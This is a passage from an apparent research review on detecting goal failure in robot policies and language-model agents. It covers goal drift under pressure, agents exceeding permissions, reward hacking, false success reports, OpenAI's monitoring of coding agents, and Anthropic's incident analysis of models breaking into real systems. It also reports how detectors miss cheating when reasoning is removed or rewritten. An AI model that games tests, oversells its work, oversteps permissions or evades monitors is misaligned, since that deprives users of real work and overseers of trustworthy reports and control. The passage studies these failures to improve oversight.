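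Robots can fail while acting consistently. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the scenes and instructions of a standard set of simulated tasks. One robot had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. When random letters replaced its instruction, it made almost the same movements without hesitating. When the bottle was missing, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) finds that an instruction can select one of several memorized movements. With a new object in the scene, the robot may smoothly perform a different task from its training. Successive plans drawn from one memorized movement should agree, so STAC would probably not raise an alarm.

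A test with moved objects gives indirect support for this concern. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made four slightly altered copies of a policy and measured how much their planned actions differed from one another and from the original's. This needs successful runs to set a threshold but no labeled failures. They compared it with plans sampled repeatedly from the unaltered policy and with the entropy score from FIPER. The table gives the area under the curve for two groups of tasks in which objects had moved:

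| Detector | Tasks about spatial relations | Tasks about handling different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Entropy of planned positions | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Altered copies | 0.96 | 0.64 |

In the second group, the policy succeeded in only 21% of runs, yet the first two detectors did no better than guessing. One would expect this if the robots were confidently reaching for the objects' old positions, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

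To study goal failure, researchers need to record what a failing robot did. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) runs each instruction ten times and counts how often the robot took the Coke, the Sprite or the Fanta, and how often it took none of them. Taking the wrong can is goal failure and fumbling is capability failure, but a single success rate would combine the two. *APT* (2026) also sorts failures by type. In 20 trials that required several tasks in a row, the policy π0.5 failed every time, and every failure concerned language. In 12 trials the robot did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time, and in 8 it misidentified the target within a task. None of the consistency studies reports its detection rate separately for failures like these.

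Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, directly tested detection of wrong-task failures. They paired half of their recordings of successful demonstrations with a different instruction of the same type, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifts the red one. The robot performs these tasks competently, and its behavior is wrong only because it doesn't match the instruction. A detector that sees only the recording cannot do better than guessing, which is the simplest case of the theoretical limit on detecting goal failure.

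The detector is a vision-language model that receives the instruction and images from the run. It needs labeled examples, but the researchers could produce these by swapping instructions, without causing any real failures. On simulated tasks it was right in 91% of cases, compared with 58% for GPT-4o without special training. Its reported precision and recall imply that it caught about 87% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected about 6% of the correct pairs. At these rates, if 1% of runs were on the wrong task, only about 13% of the runs it flagged would be real mismatches.

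On recordings of real robots, accuracy fell to 74%, even after further training on such recordings. Another general model, Qwen2.5-VL, reached 75% with no special training. Training only in simulation gave at most 62%, so a company would probably need examples from its own robots. A robot that misunderstands an instruction may also combine parts of two tasks or stop halfway, but the test mismatches were made by swapping instructions and do not include such cases.

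Some failures are also harder to detect than others. *Guardian* (2025), another detector based on a vision-language model, detected 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress and 85% of those in which it handled the wrong object, but only 61% of those in which it left an object in the wrong state or place. In this last group, the robot picks up the right object and completes the movement, so only the object's final state or position shows the failure.

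## Language-model agents in test environments: goal drift and its detection

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in words. Developers put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the agent's context, and users add their own requests. A monitor can compare the agent's actions with this text, whereas the CoinRun agent's intended goal existed only as a reward in the simulator.

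Users don't write down some of the limits they take for granted, and an agent may drift from its goal during a long task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this drift is hard to detect in real time because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible.

### Why a written goal can weaken

A long context is one possible cause of goal drift. In an example from *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), a coding agent steers a robot arm for hundreds of steps, each adding text or images to its context. By the time the arm nears an obstacle, the context holds tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), and the rule about the obstacle is near the beginning. The paper cites studies in which language models made less use of material in the middle of long inputs and followed the system prompt less closely after only a few turns.

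*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) studies long dialogues in which a model may still recall a constraint but no longer act on it. Asking an agent to repeat its instructions is therefore a weak test of whether it is following them.

Many agents save space by replacing older parts of their context with a summary. Experiments in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) suggest that the danger comes from leaving out the operator's limits, rather than from shortening the context itself. A summary might record that the agent has deleted 40 of 60 old files but omit the instruction to ask before deleting anything from the finance folder.

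*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) uses "commitment drift" to mean that the goal is missing from later contexts. In "binding drift", the goal is still there, but the model loses track of what the goal refers to. For example, an agent might still have the goal of refunding a customer's second order but refund the third instead. A monitor can detect a missing goal by searching the current context for it, but to catch the wrong refund, it must compare the action with the list of orders.

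Agents can also drift from an instruction when it conflicts with preferences they learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a constraint in the system prompt and then pressured them to violate it. The agents were much more likely to violate constraints that opposed strongly held values, such as security and privacy, than constraints that supported those values.

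### Drift under pressure

In a stock-trading simulation, Arike and colleagues used the system prompt to instruct an agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. They then pressured it with news items and emails favoring the other goal, without ever ordering it to change. In a second setup, called goal switching, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return on its own to reducing emissions.

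The drift score based on the agent's spending measures drift through actions. Goal switching also required a measure of drift through inaction, because the agent ended the profit phase holding stocks that it then needed to sell. This score is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks, minus the same share in the undisturbed baseline run. If the shares are 35% and 5%, the score is 0.30. An agent that spends all its new money correctly but keeps its old holdings can score 0 for actions and 0.30 for inaction, so a monitor that checks only trades would miss the drift.

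Both scores count negative differences as zero before averaging over 20 runs, so random variation can look like slight drift. If an agent's share of suitable purchases is 0.1 above the baseline in half of the runs and 0.1 below it in the other half, the average score is 0.05 even though the agent has not drifted.

The effects were much larger under pressure. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the four models' action scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A more emphatic prompt to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other significantly reduced drift in every model.

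Even with the emphatic prompt, most models had trouble with goal switching. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through actions in all 240 of its goal-switching runs, some of which exceeded 90,000 tokens. It showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. Across models, drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through actions.

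To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift was then much lower in nearly all cases, so length alone doesn't explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of behavior in their context, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

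The researchers also asked the agents to state their goals at the end of the runs that combined goal switching with pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. The answers matched the drift scores well, but the agents had no reason in the simulation to conceal a change of goal.

### Drift inherited from another agent

If agents copy the behavior in their context, a reliable model might go wrong by taking over from an unreliable one. Menon and colleagues tested this in the same simulation, with a drift score that needs no baseline run:

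drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget.

The newer score is 0 for an agent with all its money in suitable stocks and 1 for an agent with all its money in unsuitable stocks. The choice of score matters for agents that were wrong from the start. An agent that buys only unsuitable stocks in both the baseline run and the test run gets an action score of 0 by Arike and colleagues' method, but 1 by the newer method.

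Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal of maximizing profits, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then let each model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted:

| Model | Takeover after 30 steps of pressure | Takeover after a 32-step temporary goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Returned to the goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | No consistent full return |
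| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking versions | Usually recognized the goal but didn't pursue it fully | No consistent full return |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard version) and Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | No consistent full return |

In the last column, the models that fell short mostly invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks, which is again drift through inaction.

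A monitor that compares an agent with its recent past can give the wrong result when a model takes over a transcript that has already drifted from the goal. A model that continues the drift acts much like the earlier transcript, so its behavior appears normal, while GPT-5.1's return to the goal appears as a sudden change. The monitor has to compare the agent's behavior with the original instruction or with a record from before the drift began.

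Short obedience tests did not predict which models would resist drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, but drifted easily in several of the longer tests. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user message, although they resisted drift better than Qwen in some settings.

The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure favored treating the sickest first. The drift score was the share of insured-uninsured pairs that the agent put in the wrong order. With two patients of each kind there are four such pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives a score of 0.25. A score of zero means the agent followed the written instruction, even if a sicker patient had to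 wait. When models took over a drifted run after the pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

Menon and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are also affected by problems they inherit. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models took over sessions in which a weaker model had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test. They had to repair the work and tell the team. They passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In 44 of 165 coding takeovers, the final code still contained the cheat.

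In many of these cases, the model labeled the cheat as wrong but kept it. A self-consistency check could detect this without any reward by comparing the model's comments with the code it submits. The check would miss a model that kept the cheat without commenting on it.

### Exceeding permission without pressure

Agents can also exceed their permissions when nobody argues for a different goal. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do this while completing a user's task. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a quarterly financial report for the marketing team. One agent reads the report and emails the summary. Another also reads confidential board minutes and adds next quarter's budget plans to the email.

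The researchers built 648 tasks with simulated tools, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. They distinguished four kinds of overstepping: reading data the task doesn't call for, using tools outside the agent's permission, doing more than the user asked, and continuing after the work should have ended. A program counted a run as drifting if any tool call matched an entry on that task's list of violations. A language model judged separately whether the agent had completed the task, without seeing the unauthorized steps.

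The study covers 13 models and 25,207 runs. These are the results for some of the models with ordinary tool use:

| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% | 53% |
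| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

The models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43–61% of runs. Llama-4-Maverick seldom overstepped, but it completed few tasks. Splitting planning and execution between two components reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of overstepping from 61% to 8%, but among the runs without overstepping, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. In a monitor that reports only violations, both results would look like improvements.

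These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The researchers designed the tasks to be tempting, and the automatic quality check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted. Tasks that kept failing the check went to human review.

In 86% of tasks, at least one run succeeded without a violation, so completing a task rarely required one. However, one person audited 20 of the tasks and found problems with the permitted path in six and with the success criteria in six. Only 12 passed all five of the audit's checks.

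Three language models also examined 600 drifting runs to judge whether the first violation helped with the task. By majority vote, it did in 97.4% of cases. The judges agreed 92.4% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.045:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Because nearly all the answers were "yes", chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. The judges' votes are therefore weak evidence about why the agents overstepped. The drift rates come from the lists of violations rather than from these votes, but those lists can miss violations that nobody anticipated.

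Unnecessary data access tended to happen in the first half of a run, while unrequested work and failure to stop came mostly in the second half. A monitor that checks only the final result would be too late to prevent an agent from reading private records.

### Detectors tested on labeled transcripts

A language-model agent's transcript often contains its reasoning as well as its actions, which gives a detector more information than a game or robot usually provides. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a detector for reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's automatic check without doing the intended task. For example, an agent might read the checking program and copy the expected answers from it.

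The transcripts came from command-line tasks in a benchmark called Terminal-Wrench. The detector works in two steps:

1. A small neural network turns each transcript into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. Training places transcripts close together if their labels agree on whether the agent earned the reward, whether it cheated and whether its prompt had told it to cheat.
2. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, converts the embedding into a probability of cheating.

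Belenky and colleagues compared this detector with GPT-5.4 acting as a judge:

| Detector | Transcripts | Area under the curve | Cheating caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding detector | 690 | 0.947 | 83% |
| Embedding detector | 442 | 0.965 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 442 | 0.951 | 71% |
| Embedding detector, reasoning removed | 690 | 0.621 | 9% |

The smaller set leaves out agents that were told to cheat but didn't, because the judge tended to flag their reasoning as suspicious. On the same 442 transcripts, the embedding detector caught 91% of the cheating and the judge caught 71%. The researchers estimate that the detector costs about one ten-thousandth as much per transcript as the judge.

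The cheaper detector depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning, however. Even a version trained from scratch without that text caught only 23% of the cheating at a 5% false positive rate. In the benchmark's own tests, language-model judges caught 44% without the reasoning. An agent that stopped explaining itself would therefore be much harder to monitor, especially with the cheaper detector. Rewriting the reasoning in neutral language also let 7 of 30 cheating transcripts go undetected.

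All the cheating agents had been prompted to cheat. A language model then rewrote their messages to hide the instruction, and the researchers discarded the 34% of rewritten transcripts that still revealed it. Only cheating transcripts were rewritten, so the detector may have learned some of the rewriter's style. It could do worse on agents that start cheating on their own.

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, compares text with reference sentences instead of training on whole transcripts. The system looks for "persona drift" in coding assistants, such as forgetting a user's rules or repeating a mistake the user has already pointed out. It uses two lists of sentences, one describing desired behavior and one describing known mistakes. An embedding model measures how similar each new user prompt is to these sentences, and the score is

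average similarity to the three closest desired behaviors − average similarity to the three closest mistakes.

If the averages are 0.52 and 0.58, the score is −0.06, which is below the threshold of −0.032 and triggers a warning. When the reference sentences were abstract maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the area under the curve was 0.51, close to guessing. Rewriting them as concrete first-person actions raised it to 0.79.

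The final figure was 0.92, but the test set contained only 100 hand-written prompts, and Wang had used some of the misclassified ones to write new reference sentences. The abstract reports 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but the body of the paper says those results will follow.

A more basic problem is that the system scores the user's prompt, not the agent's response. If a user asks for careful testing and the agent skips it, the prompt still resembles desired behavior. To detect that failure, a monitor would have to compare the request with the agent's actions.

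Transcript detectors also lose precision when failures are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined 11 earlier evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. In their own tests, a detector with an area under the curve of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of sessions contained an attack, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. If 2% of runs involved cheating, the embedding detector for cheating, at its 5% false-positive rate, would be correct in only about a quarter of its alarms.

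Unfamiliar tools caused further errors. Abbasi and colleagues measured the share of tool calls in a test that used tools from the detector's training data. When this share fell below about half, the ranking of some detectors reversed. Training had never adjusted the part of the detector that handled unknown tools. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely solved this problem, but developers who test only with familiar tools would miss it.

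### Comparing an agent with its past, its other runs and its instructions

Without labeled transcripts, a monitor can still compare an agent with three references:

| Reference | What the monitor checks | If the agent was wrong from the start |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's past behavior | Whether its behavior has changed | No alarm if it continues as before |
| Repeated runs of the same task | Whether it acts the same way each time | No alarm if it makes the same mistake each time |
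| The written instruction | Whether its actions fit the text | Possible alarm if the text rules out what it does |

Companies already compare present with past data to monitor ordinary prediction models, and *Agent Drift* (2026) adapts this approach to language-model agents, for which correct answers are often unavailable. One common measure is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

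where pᵢ and qᵢ are the present and past shares of category i. It equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. If an agent used to read files in 80% of its tool calls and write them in 20%, and the shares are now 60% and 40%, the index is about 0.20. The change may be drift, or users may simply be asking for more documents. If the agent has always read confidential files and continues to do so at the same rate, the index is zero.

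*Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that monitoring outputs alone is not enough and proposes also tracking changes in an agent's written reasoning. A large, lasting change would be a reason for a person to review the agent, though reasoning that stays stable can still be wrong.

Researchers have tested repeated runs more directly. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models each answer 200 questions ten times by searching for and reading documents. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, 82–87% of its answers were correct. With four or more sequences, accuracy fell to 41–65%. Part of this difference arose because harder questions produced both more variation and more errors.

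The best measures of disagreement detected wrong answers with areas under the curve between 0.62 and 0.78. For three of the models, on a subset of the questions, disagreement worked better than asking the models how confident they were. When three runs had to agree before the system gave an answer, three of the four models were 87–88% accurate but answered only 54–62% of the questions.

Comparing a model's repeated runs can miss errors that it makes consistently. On 5.5–10% of questions, a model followed nearly the same path every time and was still wrong. These cases made up 61% of the errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, but 25% of the errors by Llama 3.1 70B. More consistent models may therefore be harder to monitor by repetition, even if they make fewer mistakes overall.

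Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested office tasks such as finding contacts and scheduling meetings. Six models did each of 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. For each pair of runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other:

similarity = 1 − changes needed / length of the longer sequence.

The sequences "search, read, send" and "search, send" differ by one step out of three, so their similarity is 0.67. When the average similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. About 60% of differences first appeared in the first two steps, so a monitor could often detect them early.

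The details the models gave to the tools, such as search terms and dates, varied more than the sequence of tools, but this variation did not predict errors. Most of it was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Those details can still determine whether an agent fails its goal, since it would use the same tool to send a contract to the client or to a competitor.

In Cao and colleagues' study, overstepping also tended to recur. For the three models that overstepped most, tasks with a violation in at least one of four runs had one in 83–86% of runs on average. Comparing the runs would therefore often show agreement on the unauthorized action. This fits Hägele and colleagues' distinction between variance and bias, because comparing repeated runs measures only variance.

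Repeating a task to check an agent's consistency also has practical limits, because a company can't send the same email or make the same payment ten times. It can instead repeat the task with simulated tools, as Yagubyan did, or compare the agent's plans before any are carried out.

A written instruction helps a monitor detect a mistake only if the instruction covers that mistake. Belenky and colleagues give the example of a user who wants reliable code and asks for unit tests. The agent may write tests that pass whether or not the code works. A monitor that checks only whether the tests exist would miss this.

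The confidential board minutes pose a similar problem, because the user asked for a summary and may not have said which records were off limits. *The Missing Boundary* recommends that agents store their permissions, forbidden actions, stopping conditions and requirements to ask for confirmation separately from the task history. A monitor could check the agent's actions against these stored rules and raise an alarm when the agent tries to open the minutes, before it reads them.

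## Records of language-model agents in real use

In test environments, researchers can score a detector because they know which runs went wrong. A company whose agents write code or handle refunds doesn't know which sessions failed, so it often has a second language model read the record of each session and judge whether the agent did what its user wanted. This judgment, which can also be wrong, takes the place of the missing reward.

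### OpenAI's internal monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. It monitors 99.9% of this traffic, and most of the rest comes from custom or local setups. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It reads everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. That may be soon enough to stop a long task, but an agent can delete or upload a file in seconds.

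The monitor found agents that tried to work around restrictions, hide actions from monitoring, upload files to the public internet or manipulate their users with planted instructions. OpenAI attributed such behavior to overeagerness to finish the user's task. It had found no sabotage, scheming (covert pursuit of a goal of the model's own) or sandbagging (deliberately poor work). But an agent can do serious damage without any goal beyond its task. Later in 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation.

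In one case, an automated loop asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually began responding with hostile instructions aimed at the user. OpenAI interpreted this as extreme confusion. A reader of the report argued that the agent was trying to make the questions stop, but the researcher who presented the monitoring replied that the instructions would probably not have stopped the loop. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the agent was confused, which would be a capability failure, or deliberately trying to end the conversation, which would be closer to a goal failure.

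Another reader objected more generally that if a model did start scheming, a monitor built from the same model might deliberately not report it. The researcher agreed that collusion is a risk and said that several monitors, including older models, check every session. He still favored the most powerful models as the main monitors, partly because the misbehavior seen so far came mostly from models trying too hard to complete the task.

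A second monitor helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the first's. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of failures. Together they miss 4% if their misses are independent, and 20% if they miss the same failures. Models from one company share much of their training, so the figure for two of them is probably in between.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, plus cases they had not reported. This is a weak test, because employees mostly notice conspicuous failures. When a reader asked about attacks designed to escape detection, the researcher called testing the monitor against them a high priority.

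### How well a judge can replace a reward

Judges have done poorly in some tests where the correct verdict was known. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the system's records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Across 9,876 runs of simulated customer service, 36% of the failed runs ended in a false success.

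Advani used five language models as judges, with several different prompts, to tell false successes from real ones. The best area under the curve was only 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the areas were between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges usually rated an agent that reported its failure below one that falsely claimed success. Using such verdicts as a reward in training would encourage false claims.

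A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. However, it needed labeled runs for training, and it scored only about 0.7 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

Advani also reports that if people review 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is misleading because the reported precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with almost half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of the false successes in its test runs by flagging 10% of those runs. The areas under the curve are a fairer comparison because they are not affected by the proportion of false successes.

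The judges in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are much weaker than current models. A judge's performance also depends on what it reads, as Mohammadi (2026) showed in *trajectory-judge* using a simulated support desk. Mohammadi inserted a single fault into each of a set of correct runs and compared the judge's verdicts on the faulty and original versions. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct originals just as often because the text it read was identical.

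When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct runs. However, the faults were artificial, and real sessions are messier. The instruction is also not always enough, since Advani's judges had benefited little from being told to work through each run step by step.

Some failures leave few signs that a judge could detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a run with a missing step still consists of ordinary text and tool use. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) categorizes the failed phone tasks that judges accepted as successes. In some, the final screen merely resembled the right one, or the agent had done only part of the task. In others, the judge overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest". Such a judge would approve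 an agent that competently pursued the wrong goal, for example by booking an expensive flight for someone who asked for the cheapest one.

### Comparing an agent's claims with its tool outputs

In a 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions, a judge checked whether the agent's claims matched the results its own tools had returned, a narrower question than whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers called it "overselling" when an agent made its work sound more complete, more certain or better tested than the evidence supported.

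Some of the sessions came from the researchers' own coding agents and the rest from SWE-chat, a public dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The developers in the dataset work on public projects and have installed a tool that logs their sessions and links them to the code they finally save. The dataset has grown to almost 18,000 sessions with 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These developers are early adopters who agreed to public logging, so they may not be typical users.

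The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed a fixed procedure:

1. Collect the agent's claims about what it did, what works and what it tested.
2. For each claim, find the evidence in the transcript, such as test results, error messages or the absence of any test.
3. Decide whether the evidence contradicts the claim, or whether the agent claimed to have verified something it never checked.
4. Exclude accurate reports, clearly labeled estimates and claims whose specific gaps the agent disclosed.

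A claim counted only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report and the claim would have misled a reasonable user. It still counted if the agent later apologized. The judge then marked a case as severe if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going into use, or if the behavior was flagrant.

Three examples show how these rules apply. One agent had to interview its user about a design, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each question, saved the decisions as the user's own and presented a summary of them. This was severe because it was flagrant, even though the user soon noticed and the harm was small. Another agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. That was overselling but not severe. A third agent reported that 256 tests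 had passed, which matched the test program's output.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed every case marked as severe. It first wrote the strongest argument that the behavior had not occurred, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read the cases where the two models disagreed and used them to refine the rules. They had also checked earlier versions against 100 randomly chosen sessions and a small set of transcripts they had labeled by hand.

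The skeptical reviewer received only cases that the first judge had marked, so it could remove false alarms but could not find missed cases. The first judge was a Claude model, and many of the agents probably were too. If Claude models tend to miss some kind of false claim, a reviewer from another company can't correct for that unless it also checks the sessions that the first judge passed.

In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling. Under a separate set of rules, 1.9% contained severe "monitor evasion", meaning that the agent weakened or skipped a review of its work without permission.

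The study can't show which models oversell most, because developers used different models for different work. For example, suppose two models each break review rules in 4% of the sessions that have them. If half of the first model's sessions have review rules but only 5% of the second's do, their overall rates will be 2% and 0.2%, although the models behave identically. In the study, one developer's sessions made up almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, perhaps because that developer had written unusually explicit review rules. A fair comparison would require testing every model on the same tasks.

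Comparing an agent's claims with its tool outputs is a self-consistency check. It is stronger than comparing two of the agent's statements, because a test program's output does not depend on what the agent says about it. However, the agent still chooses which tests to run and sometimes writes them. The researchers also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the judge has to read the whole transcript to confirm that something never happened.

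### False reports and wrong goals

An agent may give a false report because it misread a test result, because it learned in training that confident summaries earn approval, or because it is trying to look successful whether or not the work is done. The first is a mistake of competence, and only the last clearly involves a wrong goal. A single false statement is consistent with all three explanations.

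The study's rules partly exclude one of these explanations. A case does not count as severe if the agent had some basis for its claim but was wrong. The study also requires that an accurate report was easy to give, which helps to exclude agents that were incapable of one. But a single session is rarely enough to show that the agent's behavior fits some other goal. An agent that consistently overstated its success across many different tasks would provide better evidence.

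In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such failures in 20,574 coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat. They counted a failure only when the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of the 16,118 failures they found, the agent reported inaccurately on its own work. These roughly 3,600 cases amount to about one for every six sessions. The figure is much higher than 1.8% partly because it includes minor cases. The logs did not show what caused 48% of the inaccurate reports.

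In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent had also violated an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't. These cases are closer to goal failure, because the log shows what the developer wanted and that the agent did something else. But an agent can also violate an instruction because it forgot or misunderstood it.

Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often over time, but a growing share of their objections concerned false reports and violated instructions. One explanation they suggest is that training rewards working code more reliably than honest reporting. If so, the fault lies in the reward, as it did with the claw that hovered in front of the camera.

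An agent with a wrong goal may still report its actions truthfully. For example, it might use confidential board minutes in a summary and list them among its sources. Its claims would match the record, so detecting the failure would require information about what the user intended.

### Surprising evidence that did not change behavior

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The incidents show that an agent can receive surprising evidence, and even remark on it, without changing what it does.

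To study the most serious incident, Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of the model involved, Claude Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only three of its actions, about 1%. In 72% of actions it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not consider whether the system was real.

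The gap between 79% and 1% is partly due to the method. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output came from a real system, but did not ask the original model. The original model had also been told explicitly that it was in a simulation, which was a good reason to doubt any single sign to the contrary.

That reason should have weakened as the signs accumulated. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees an output that is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance that it is on the real internet rises from 1% to only about 4%, so it may reasonably carry on. But five independent outputs of this kind multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 91%. An agent that explains away each sign separately and then returns to its original belief never becomes that confident.

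In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that the surroundings were real. The model then mentioned that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

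Information also lost influence quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the same reminder had come three turns earlier.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two thirds of replays. That share fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator gave a firm instruction. The model's behavior depended on whether it had permission, so a monitor that measured only how realistic or surprising the evidence was would have missed the reason for it.

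A monitor can discount evidence in the same way. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a Claude model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, it was convinced that the environment was simulated and flagged only about 1% of the actions. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. In the tests of cheating detectors, removing the reasoning had made detection much worse, so access to the reasoning can help a monitor detect a failure or lead it to dismiss one. A company could run its monitor with and without the reasoning and have people review the sessions where the verdicts differ.

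The experiment with separate copies also suggests a way to look for failures without labels, by measuring how often a fresh copy of the agent interprets an observation differently from the agent itself. Anthropic used this comparison to analyze an incident it already knew about. Using it as an alarm would also require testing it on agents that really are in simulations, because fresh copies might mistake a good simulation for the real internet just as often.

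### How many alarms would be correct

The following example estimates a detector's precision in real use. It is only illustrative, because its figures come from different data. Assume that 1.8% of sessions contain a severe failure, the rate of severe overselling in SWE-chat. Assume also that a detector catches 83% of failures at a false-positive rate of 5%, as the transcript-embedding detector did on cheating agents in test environments. In 10,000 sessions:

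| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a severe failure | 180 | 149 |
| Without one | 9,820 | 491 |
| Total | 10,000 | 640 |

Only 149 of the 640 alarms, or about 23%, are correct. A reviewer would read about four flagged sessions for each real failure.

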